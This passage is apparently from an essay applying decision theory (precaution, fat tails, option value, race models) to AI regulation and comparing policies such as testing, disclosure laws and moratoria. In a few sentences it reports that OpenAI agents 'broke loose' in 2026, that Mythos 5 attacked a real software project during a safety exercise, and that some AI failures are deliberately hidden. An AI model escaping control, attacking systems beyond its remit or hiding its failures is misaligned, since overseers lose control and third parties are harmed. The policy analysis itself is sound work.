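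The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* mentions many historical cases in which people argued against regulation because final proof was lacking. These cases are evidence against critics who find the weak precautionary principle trivial because hardly anyone demands complete certainty before taking precautions. In the debate over AI, the weak principle excludes the popular argument that governments should do nothing because nobody has shown AGI to be dangerous. A sceptic can still argue that the danger is improbable or that the proposed measures cost too much.

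The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form has a worse problem. Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against creating risks forbids them all. Such a rule would forbid an AI company from training a more powerful model, because the model might cause a catastrophe. It would also forbid a government from stopping the company, because that might delay a treatment that would have saved millions of people, or leave AI development to a less careful country.

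Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more than missed gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. A machine that turns on its makers is easy to picture, but nobody can name the patients who would die because AI did not discover a drug. The same bias can also lead people to underestimate the dangers of AI, since they tend to worry less about a disaster that has never happened than about one they remember.

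The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Sunstein attacks a version of the precautionary principle that few people hold. His argument assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Most versions require a serious threat, and in many past cases the two risks were far from equal. This is a good answer for modest measures such as testing, which is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. It is weaker for a long moratorium, which might lead to many deaths.

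### Gardiner's conditions and Steel's reply

Gardiner avoids paralysis by restricting maximin to a few cases. He takes his conditions from the philosopher John Rawls:

- The people deciding have no reliable information about the probabilities.
- They care little about what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees.
- The other choices could have unacceptable results.

In a 2006 paper, he added that the threats must be realistic. Hopster finds that scholars of the principle seem to agree on this requirement. Without it, a person could cite any imaginary disaster to counter any other.

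Gardiner argued that climate change meets the conditions, partly because cutting emissions would cost little. Economists then put the cost at about 2% of world production. Thomas Schelling, an economist he quotes, calculated that a permanent loss of that size would delay a doubling of American income per head only from 2060 to 2062.

A moratorium on advanced AI is a harder case. The possibility of mass death and experts' disagreement about the probabilities give it some support. But people may care a great deal about the medicine and wealth they would give up, and the more transformative they expect AI to be, the larger they will expect those gains to be. A moratorium also provides little guarantee against disaster if one country or company can break it. Safeguards would require people to give up much less, but they provide an even weaker guarantee. No policy in the illustrative table both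 requires little sacrifice and is certain to prevent disaster.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. When a cheap measure is sure to prevent a catastrophe, almost every rule favours it, so the example gives no guidance for hard cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects instead that everyday precautions in navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong.

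Steel answers Sunstein with proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. He divides it into two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

One version of the precautionary principle bans any activity that might cause irreversible harm. A ban on AI might also cause irreversible harm, so this version forbids both AI and the ban, and it fails the consistency test. Another version requires safeguards wherever there is scientific evidence that a technology could kill a tenth of humanity. If that evidence exists for advanced AI, this version supports testing and monitoring without also forbidding them, because nobody has comparable evidence that they could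 kill so many people. It might not support a long moratorium if there were equally good evidence that the moratorium could lead to deaths on that scale.

This answers the charge of paralysis but leaves open how much safety to aim for. Steel would have people first set a safety target, then look for the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. If the target in the illustrative table is a worst loss of no more than 50, safeguards are enough, and they result in a smaller loss than the moratorium in the benign futures. If the target is 45, only the moratorium meets it. Steel's principle therefore can't settle a dispute between people who want different levels of safety, though it requires them to state the level they want.

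### Weitzman and losses without a limit

The sceptic's choice in the worked example changed when the dangerous losses became 2.6 times as large. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), by the economist Martin Weitzman, argues more generally that the rarest and worst outcomes can dominate the calculation.

The expected loss depends on how fast probability falls as losses grow. Suppose a loss of 10 has a 1% chance, and each tenfold larger loss is 100 times less likely. The losses of 10, 100 and 1,000 then add 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 to the expected loss, and the sum stays close to 0.11 however far the series continues. If each tenfold larger loss is instead only five times less likely, the same losses add 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the sum grows without limit. Statisticians call the second distribution fat-tailed.

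Weitzman gave a reason to expect fat tails. People estimate how variable the climate is from a limited record, which can't rule out that it is much more variable than it has looked. He combined this with a standard assumption in economics, that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under these conditions, society should give up almost everything it has now to secure a little more in the worst case. He called this result the dismal theorem.

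Weitzman didn't propose unlimited spending. An analyst can put a ceiling on the loss, for example by assigning a finite value to the survival of civilisation. But the answer may then depend mostly on where the analyst puts the ceiling, which the available data can't determine. Weitzman concluded that cost-benefit analysis gives a false impression of precision when catastrophe is possible.

William Nordhaus, an economist known for his models of climate policy, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm of losing consumption has no upper bound. People behave as if that harm is bounded, since they accept small risks of death for modest benefits. By the same reasoning, society would also have to spend without limit on asteroids and every other conceivable disaster, which is impossible. The economist Robert Pindyck showed in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change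 Policy* (2011) that if the harm is bounded, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one.

These criticisms refute the conclusion that any expense is justified, but not Weitzman's warning about precision. That warning may apply even more strongly to AGI than to the climate, because we have a limited record of the climate and none of AGI. But the case for concern about AI doesn't depend on a fat tail. The LEAP experts' median estimates of 2% to 10% by 2100 are ordinary probabilities of a very large loss, so most of the argument holds even if the loss has an upper limit.

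### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough loss can make up for any small probability, anyone who can describe such a loss can demand anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks for Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will do so is one in ten quadrillion. The expected return is still 100 happy days for the one he gives up, so if Pascal maximises expected value, he must hand over the wallet.

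Nearly everyone thinks Pascal should refuse the mugger, but philosophers disagree about why. One proposal is that value has an upper limit, so the mugger can't keep raising the value of his offer. Another is to ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating any probability below one in 10,000 as zero, because that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day, and such men did not worry about it.

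AI risk is high enough to count by Buffon's standard, even on most sceptics' estimates. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration put it at 0.12%, which is 12 times his threshold. But whether a risk exceeds the threshold depends on the period over which it is measured. If the sceptics' risk is spread evenly over the 77 years to 2100, it comes to about one in 64,000 a year, and a government that looked only one year ahead would ignore it every year. The total risk is the same either way, which is a reason to distrust fixed thresholds.

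The sceptics' estimate doesn't justify unlimited spending either. If the catastrophe would kill nearly all of the 8 billion people now alive, a 0.12% chance of it amounts to about 9.6 million expected deaths. A programme that removed a hundredth of the risk would save 96,000 lives on average, and at $1 million a life it would be worth up to $96 billion. That is a lot of money for a risk most people would call small, and the calculation doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people.

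The objection is stronger against some other arguments about AI. An advocate might claim that a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction is worth funding because the future could contain vast numbers of people. Counting only people alive today, the project would save less than a hundredth of one life in expectation, so the argument depends entirely on future people. The project may also have an equally tiny chance of causing extinction, for example by making a dangerous system look safe, and nobody could tell which chance is larger.

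The case for a policy depends on the probability that it will prevent a catastrophe, which can be small even when the risk of catastrophe is high. If the risk is 10% but a particular rule has only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe, its supporters are still relying on a very small probability.

Hattiangadi and colleagues could use the mugging objection if they were right that the probability of doom is minuscule, but they would have to defend a figure far below the one well-informed sceptics gave.

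### What inaction requires under each rule

The figures here again use the illustrative losses.

| Rule | What a person must believe to choose no added precaution |
|---|---|
| Expected value | The chance of danger is below 9% if AGI comes soon, or 13% if it comes late |
| Buchak's rule, with p² | The chance of danger is below 5% if AGI comes soon, or 7% if it comes late |
| Maximin | There is no realistic chance of danger, or precautions could do as much harm as the catastrophe |
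| Minimax regret | There is no realistic chance of danger, or safeguards waste more when needless than they save when needed |
| Robust decision making | Doing nothing is acceptable under every credible set of probabilities |
| Weak precaution | The available measures cost more than they are worth |
| Strong precaution | Developers have shown that AI is safe |

None of these rules justifies inaction just because AGI will arrive late. If late arrival is certain, safeguards have the smallest worst loss, at 20, compared with 30 for a moratorium and 40 for no added precaution. They also have the smallest regret, at 3, compared with 30 and 20 respectively. Someone sure that AGI is decades away has a good reason to reject a long moratorium, and perhaps a reason to introduce safeguards later, but no reason to forgo them.

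A low probability of catastrophe can justify inaction, but under expected value it must be low relative to the size of the catastrophe. In the table, the worst loss is only 20 times what safeguards cost if AGI comes soon and proves benign. The real ratio could be in the thousands. At the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, safeguards that halved the risk would save 4.8 million lives on average, worth $4.8 trillion at $1 million a life. To oppose safeguards that cost less than that on expected-value grounds, the sceptics would also have to believe that the safeguards would barely reduce the risk. That belief is reasonable for someone who thinks nobody can design protection against a system that doesn't exist yet, but it needs its own evidence, because a safeguard can be effective even when the danger is small.

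## Acting now or waiting for better evidence

The decision rules compared so far treat policy as a one-time choice. In practice, a government can leave AI alone this year and regulate it next year, or regulate now and repeal the rules later. Someone who doubts that AGI is close or dangerous can therefore accept that precautions may become necessary and still prefer to wait. Waiting is sensible if the government will learn something useful in the meantime and can still act on it.

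### What it is worth to keep a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is the standard analysis of this problem. Its example is a virgin redwood forest that an authority can either preserve or open to clear-cut logging. If the authority preserves the forest, it can still allow logging later, but it can't restore the forest once it has been cut down.

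Suppose the timber is worth 6. The standing forest will be worth 10 if future demand for wilderness is high and 0 if it is low, with even odds. An analyst who looks only at averages compares 5 with 6 and recommends logging. But an authority that waits to see the demand can keep the forest if it is worth 10 and log it otherwise, which gives an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. The freedom to decide later is worth the difference, 8 − 6 = 2. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula for this "option value":

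option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

E stands for the average over everything that might happen. Option value is never negative, because a person can always ignore what they learn. It is zero if nothing they could learn would change their choice.

Waiting does not by itself produce better evidence. If experts are still as divided about AI in ten years as the two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration were, a government that waited for them to agree will have delayed action without gaining the information it was waiting for.

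Some decisions about AI closely resemble the logging decision. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them and the developer can't get them back. A developer that keeps the weights private this year can still publish them next year.

### Permanent losses on both sides

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) writes that people who worry about irreversible harm favour "act, then learn" over "wait and learn". He thinks they are often right, but warns that precautions can have irreversible effects too. A factory owner who installs equipment to meet a new rule can't recover the money if the rule proves unnecessary.

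*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) shows how the two kinds of irreversibility compete. In its example, a policy that ends a form of pollution costs $2 billion and has expected benefits of $2.5 billion, so it is worth adopting under a conventional analysis. But in ten years society will learn whether the harm from the pollution is mild or three times as great. Adopting the policy now gives up $1.33 billion in expected savings from waiting but prevents $1.24 billion in expected damage, so waiting is slightly better. If the pollutant disappears at 1% a year instead of 2%, the expected damage from waiting rises to $1.49 billion, and the government should act now.

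In Pindyck's model, greater uncertainty about the harm strengthens the case for waiting if the average harm stays the same. That result does not carry over to an AI catastrophe, because the government in the model can still adopt an effective policy after ten years, however severe the harm turns out to be, and nobody could do so after human extinction.

The economist Charles Sims notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often matter more than irreversible damage in environmental policy. Both have counterparts in AI policy. Lifting a moratorium would not undo the deaths that occurred while it delayed a cure. Expensive rules may drive out small firms and leave a few large companies in control of AI, and repealing the rules later might not bring them back. Officials and companies also adapt to a rule and may then defend it after it no longer serves its purpose.

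Extinction is still more irreversible than any of these, since survivors can at least repair bad laws. Option value therefore favours precautions that impose little burden and are easy to repeal, such as a testing requirement with an expiry date. It gives much less support to a long moratorium, which would itself cause permanent losses.

### How likely a timely warning must be

An invented example shows what a government needs to believe in order to wait. A catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100. Acting costs 6 and prevents it. If the government waits, a warning comes in time with probability s when a catastrophe is on its way. The government then pays 6, and otherwise suffers the full loss. The expected cost of waiting is

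0.1 × [6s + 100(1 − s)] = 10 − 9.4s

This is less than 6, the cost of acting now, only if s is above about 43%. The threshold changes with the assumptions.

| Illustrative case | Waiting is better if s is above |
|---|---|
| Original example | 43% |
| Catastrophe has a 20% chance | 74% |
| Acting costs 1 | 91% |
| Acting prevents only 80% of the loss, now or later | 27% |
| Acting now prevents everything, acting later prevents 80% | 54% |
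| One in five harmless futures also produces a warning | 54% |

Cheap measures are nearly always worth taking immediately. Postponing weak measures is easier to justify, unless the delay itself makes them weak. If the chance of catastrophe is below 6%, waiting is better whatever the value of s, because acting costs more than the loss it would prevent on average.

The two reasons for low concern therefore affect this choice differently. Someone who thinks AI poses little danger would use a figure lower than 10%. Someone who expects AGI to arrive late may keep the 10% but expect a higher s, because there will be more years in which a problem could show up in weaker systems.

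The absence of a warning is also evidence. If s is 70% and no warning comes, the chance of catastrophe falls from 10% to 3.2%, and the government can reasonably choose not to act. If s is only 40%, the chance falls to 6.25%, which still justifies spending 6. In that case the government should act whether or not a warning comes, so waiting for one would not change its decision.

The value of s depends on how long the response takes. Suppose 80% of catastrophes give some sign beforehand, and the sign is equally likely to come at any time in the preceding four years. If the government needs two years to pass a law and hire inspectors, s is only 40%, and the expected cost of waiting is 6.24, slightly more than that of acting now. But suppose the government spends 1 today on drafting the law and training the inspectors, which cuts the response time to six months. Then s rises to 70%, and the total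 expected cost is 4.42, lower than that of either acting now or waiting without preparing.

Nobody has measured s for advanced AI. The incidents of 2026 show that some warnings come, though companies sometimes took months to notice them. Failures that an AI deliberately hides are the least likely to give warning.

### Adopting AI slowly in order to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Each sector in their model uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If a disaster happens, the new technology does damage in every sector that uses it, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology is. Some of those sectors can't switch back to the old technology.

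People learn from the years in which nothing goes wrong. If μ is the probability that the technology will lead to a disaster, and λ is the yearly rate at which such a disaster would strike, then μ falls over time:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Starting from 20%, with an average wait of 20 years for any disaster, μ falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. A sector should adopt the new technology when

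αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)N/(ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. α is the sector's suitability for the new technology, δ is the damage the sector would suffer in a disaster, η is the chance that it can't switch back, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is this year's gain from adopting. The right side is the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster.

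Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology grows at 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, the chance of being unable to switch back is one half, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the potential damage also grows faster, and because a short delay gives up little output compared with what the technology would later produce. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

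Several of these assumptions fit AGI badly. The equations only work if growth stays below the 4% discount rate, so they can't describe an economy growing at 10% because of AI. The model treats every year without a catastrophe as equally reassuring, however weak the technology was that year, but ten safe years with chatbots would be little evidence that a superintelligence is safe. Slow adoption by banks and hospitals also doesn't protect against a catastrophe that starts inside an AI company. The figures of 40 and 60 years therefore deserve little weight.

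Companies adopt the technology too quickly when other people bear part of the damage, a result that doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely.

### What delay costs people now alive

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked in 2024 how large a one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. He found that the answer depends on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer, and that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers death rates. He summarises this work in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025).

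A rough calculation with the later paper's assumptions shows why death rates matter so much. The value of a year of life is ū − 1/c, where ū is a constant and c is a person's yearly consumption, set at 1 for the present. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption, for someone with about 40 years left. Each year is therefore worth 4.5, which makes ū 5.5. Even unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year only from 4.5 to 5.5, so a purely selfish person should accept at most an 18% risk of death to get it. If AI doubled the person's remaining years without making them richer, the limit would be 50%.

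These limits assume that nothing improves without AI. *'The AI Dilemma'*, which summarizes and extends Jones's earlier paper, finds that ordinary economic growth weakens the case for accepting high risks. If consumption would have averaged 1.5 without AI, the 18% limit falls to 12%.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without great advances in medicine. Considering only the interests of those people, he finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of the cases he examines, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

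About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose superintelligence would prevent nearly all these deaths. For people now alive, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If the risk starts at 10% and each year of safety research halves it, the first three years lower it by 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points, but the fourth lowers it by only 0.6, so the best delay is three years. It would be seven years if AI could prevent only a tenth of the deaths, and zero if the research did not lower the risk.

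The case for building superintelligence quickly depends on a very optimistic view of what it would do for medicine, and on leaving future generations out of the calculation. Anyone who gives much weight to people not yet born will accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk. Less capable AI might also provide some of the hoped-for cures during a pause. Still, anyone who proposes a long delay should say what researchers will do with the time.

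### How much safety is worth buying

In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. His starting point is the Covid-19 pandemic, in which the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The best level of spending satisfies

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

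"Effectiveness" is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With deliberately cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the answer is 1.8%.

In the full model, people face a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, even if they care nothing about future generations. He also ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of parameter values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third.

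If the danger is 20 years away instead of ten, yearly spending in the model falls from 15.8% of GDP to 10.2%. But the spending lasts twice as long, so the total rises from about 1.6 years' GDP to about two. In this model, a later danger justifies spreading the spending over more years but not reducing the total.

Low danger has a much larger effect. With a risk of 0.1%, close to the 0.12% that the sceptics gave in the 2023 collaboration, the ideal spending in the model is zero. This result depends on how little Jones assumes spending reduces the risk. At his main values, the first 1% of a year's GDP removes only about 0.7% of the removable risk. A good testing programme might cost far less and achieve more, or it might achieve nothing. The model also doesn't include the option of waiting to learn which programmes work, so a high figure for ideal spending doesn't show that anyone could spend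 that much well today.

### When rivals will not wait

A company may be unable to wait even if waiting would make everyone safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe harms both the winner and the loser.

Suppose the first AGI has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 to everyone, whoever deploys it, and otherwise gives its owner a prize worth 10. A company that deploys first can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91. If its rival deploys first, it can expect −100, so it deploys, although both companies would be better off if neither did. Making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't change the decision, because the expected loss is the same whichever company deploys.

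Tan's conclusion that even serious accidents will not slow the race is too strong. A company faces the same expected loss from a catastrophe whether it deploys or waits only if its rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous AGI. If a year of safety work halved the danger of the company's own AGI, or if an accident led governments to stop both companies, it would have more reason to wait. Tan also cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint before a race begins is stable, provided the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

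Waiting therefore mostly benefits whoever can make all the competitors wait. Tan would change the incentives by making developers liable for unsafe deployment and having the winner share the prize. The limits on pretraining loss that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026 would also require every leading company to take part.

### Preparing too early and too late

Many people argue that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues describe both cases. If transformative AI came in the early 2030s and governments were unprepared, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while officials improvised the rules. If it came in 2050 instead, governments that had prepared in the 2020s would still have skilled staff and better ways of testing AI.

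However, money spent on a speculative danger cannot be spent on present problems, and badly designed rules can prevent people from using AI for defence. Such rules can also discourage research, and this harm is easy to underrate because nobody can count inventions that never happened. As in Pascal's mugging, the argument for acting now can also justify action against any danger, however unlikely, if the possible harm is large enough.

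Sarma and colleagues would time safety measures and labour policy differently. For dangerous capabilities, they would plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building testing facilities too early is a much smaller mistake than failing to notice the danger. They think labour policy can come later, but that governments must build the system for delivering help to displaced workers in advance, because improving unemployment insurance takes years of legislative work. They admit that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time if AGI arrives within one to four years.

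The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act on limited evidence, they may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but the danger may arrive before they are ready if they wait for strong evidence.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence can delay regulation. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed it by calling for more research. AI companies also control much of the evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. Casper and his co-authors therefore want early regulation to produce evidence, for example by requiring developers to register models and report incidents.

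In the waiting example, each ten-point increase in s lowers the expected cost of waiting by 0.94. A reporting rule that raises s by ten points would therefore be worth adopting if it costs less than 0.94, even for a government that has decided to wait. Sceptics have as much reason as anyone to support such a rule, since the reports could also show that the danger is low.

A government still needs to meet a high standard of evidence before it imposes burdensome restrictions. Cotra's worry that looser standards would allow bad policies applies much more to a moratorium than to a duty to report accidents.

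### The cost of false alarms

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It withheld the largest version, saying that people might use it to produce fake news or spam, and released larger versions in stages over the next nine months. When it released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still cite the episode as a false alarm.

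GPT-2 was much less dangerous than the publicity suggested, but that doesn't make the delay a mistake. OpenAI had warned of possible misuse and could not have recalled the model after publishing it. The delay held back wider access to a model with few practical uses for nine months, and it let OpenAI watch how people used the smaller versions. Similarly, a government that acts on a 10% risk in the waiting example will find nine times out of ten that no catastrophe was coming, but acting was still the right choice if it could not rely on a warning.

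The GPT-2 episode is weak evidence that a failed warning destroys credibility. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Warnings about AI received far more attention that year than in 2019. They might have received even more without the GPT-2 warning, but the much greater abilities of newer models probably had a larger effect.

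Missed dates may do more damage, because people tend to remember the year and forget the probability. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If a reader trusts the project and a sceptic equally, the sceptic had put the chance at 5%, and no such AI exists when 2028 begins, the reader's trust in the project should fall from 50% to 41% if it had said 35%, and to 27% if it had said 65%. A missed date is evidence against a forecast but doesn't refute it, and the evidence is stronger when the forecaster was more confident.

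Repeated misses count against a forecaster even when the forecasts are probabilities. If a forecaster gives each of five unrelated events a 50% chance, and those estimates are right, there is only a 3% chance that none of the events will happen. Repeated misses about a single event are weaker evidence against the forecaster, since they may share one cause. A missed arrival date for AGI is also almost no evidence about how dangerous AGI will be when it arrives.

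Governments may still stop listening to warnings. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has passed professional examinations and other milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, but none changed policy dramatically on its own. If there is an 80% chance of a timely warning and a 90% chance that officials heed it, s is 72%, and waiting is the better choice in the original example. If past false alarms lower the chance that officials heed the warning to 50%, s falls to 40%, just under the threshold. The government should then act before any warning comes, although the same false alarms have made it harder to persuade anyone to act.

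## How policies perform if AGI is soon or late, dangerous or benign

A government that takes the risk seriously has five main policy options: train its own experts and test AI systems, make developers disclose risks and accidents, strengthen the rest of society against AI's effects, slow the most advanced development, or ban it. By December 2026, three American states had passed disclosure laws, but the plans to slow or ban AI existed only as essays, company practices and bills.

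The table gives a judgement of how each policy would perform if a government adopted it now and kept it. The columns for dangerous AGI show what the policy would achieve, and those for benign AGI show its drawbacks.

| Policy | Whom it binds | Soon, dangerous | Soon, benign | Late, dangerous | Late, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government expertise and testing | Mainly the government | Finds some dangers but can't stop a company | Small cost | Large benefit, with years to improve the tests | Small cost every year |
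| Disclosure laws | Large AI developers | Earlier warnings, little direct protection | Paperwork | A long public record of failures | Paperwork under rules that may go out of date |
| Resilience | Governments, banks, hospitals, software makers | Some help against misuse, little against loss of control | Moderate cost, partly repaid by less ordinary crime | Large benefit against misuse | Moderate cost, partly repaid |
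| Pacing | Leading AI companies | Buys weeks or months | Delays benefits by weeks or months | Little effect until progress speeds up | Occasional short delays |
| Prohibition | Anyone building advanced AI in the country, and others only by treaty | Most protection, if other countries join | Very large loss | Protection, if the ban lasts | Large loss, growing as AGI comes within reach |

### Which policies depend on the timeline

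Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how far they depend on when AI arrives. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and track their progress, and forums for international talks are useful whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from a technology nobody uses yet. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AI may come early, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it comes late. Officials who adopt a policy that depends on timing should state which timeline they are assuming and review it as evidence arrives.

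They also recommend different signals for different areas of policy. Security policy should follow demonstrated capability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Testers therefore need access before release, and need to judge whether practical obstacles would still stop an attacker. Labour policy can follow unemployment, wages and productivity. Innovation policy should not follow any signal, because research programmes and computing centres take years to build, and stopping and restarting them with every new forecast wastes money.

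The rule for innovation is the most questionable of these. Steady public support for AI research is sensible on any timeline if AGI is benign, but it may also make a dangerous AGI arrive sooner. Sarma and colleagues treat American leadership in AI as a goal, but someone more worried about the danger would want at least part of the public support to depend on safety. They acknowledge a gap in the labour rule. If AI suddenly automated a wide range of office work, retraining might fail because comparable new jobs would not appear in time.

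### Expertise and independent testing

Testing is the least controversial policy because it restricts almost nobody and the other policies depend on it. It needs steady funding, since leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between models within two years and their questions leak into training data. Sarma and colleagues propose paying organisations outside the AI companies to keep producing new tests, some with questions that change every month. If AGI turns out to be benign, the government will have spent money on salaries and computers, and its staff can still check the AI that hospitals and ministries buy.

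Testing has weaknesses, however. Testers depend on companies for access, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show how much a company can withhold from the public. Testing can also cause harm. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an exercise set by the UK's AI Security Institute. And an agency that starts hiring in 2027 will not be much help if AGI arrives in 2028.

To address the problem of access, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that every leading company admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who check whether its safety practices work as it describes them. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, and a voluntary accord that the leading companies signed at the White House in September 2026 advocates similar steps. Evaluators who work inside a company see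 more, but they may also come to share its outlook. Regulators who station examiners inside large banks face the same problem.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks.

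California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in November that it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, though these don't begin until 2028.

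Companies of that size can easily afford the paperwork, so the cost is small if concern proves excessive. The benefit is also limited. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents began to break loose in May 2026, but the public heard nothing until the end of July. OpenAI may not have broken the law, which covers only certain incidents and has companies report them to a state office rather than the public. Anthropic took about seven months to find an incident from January, and a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have sped up that search. A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its September rate of about $65 billion a year.

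Much therefore depends on how officials apply the laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that California's choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

Congress could still override all three laws. A bipartisan House draft from June would suspend state AI laws for three years, and one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would make AI companies owe the public a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither has become law. Companies can fairly complain if they must follow dozens of different state rules, but a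 single national rule would be bad for safety if it were weaker than the state laws it replaced. Amodei, whose company would have to comply, wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

### Resilience

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when researchers develop it, so society has many chances to shape the result. They would have policymakers put most of their effort into building the capacity to react quickly to unforeseen effects, rather than trying to predict and prevent every harm. Predictions of AI's social effects have been poor. Many people expected others to use AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened when the guide was written in 2025, while hardly anyone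 expected chatbots to worsen some users' delusions.

In practice, resilience means secure software, banks that detect fraud, hospitals that can keep working during a cyberattack, and agencies that can change a rule within months. It places few duties on AI developers. Much of the spending would be worthwhile even if AI stopped improving, because ordinary criminals exploit the same weaknesses. But replacing old systems is expensive and slow. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in their original essay that restricting advanced AI to a few companies could create single points of failure, a risk that supporters of licensing tend to overlook.

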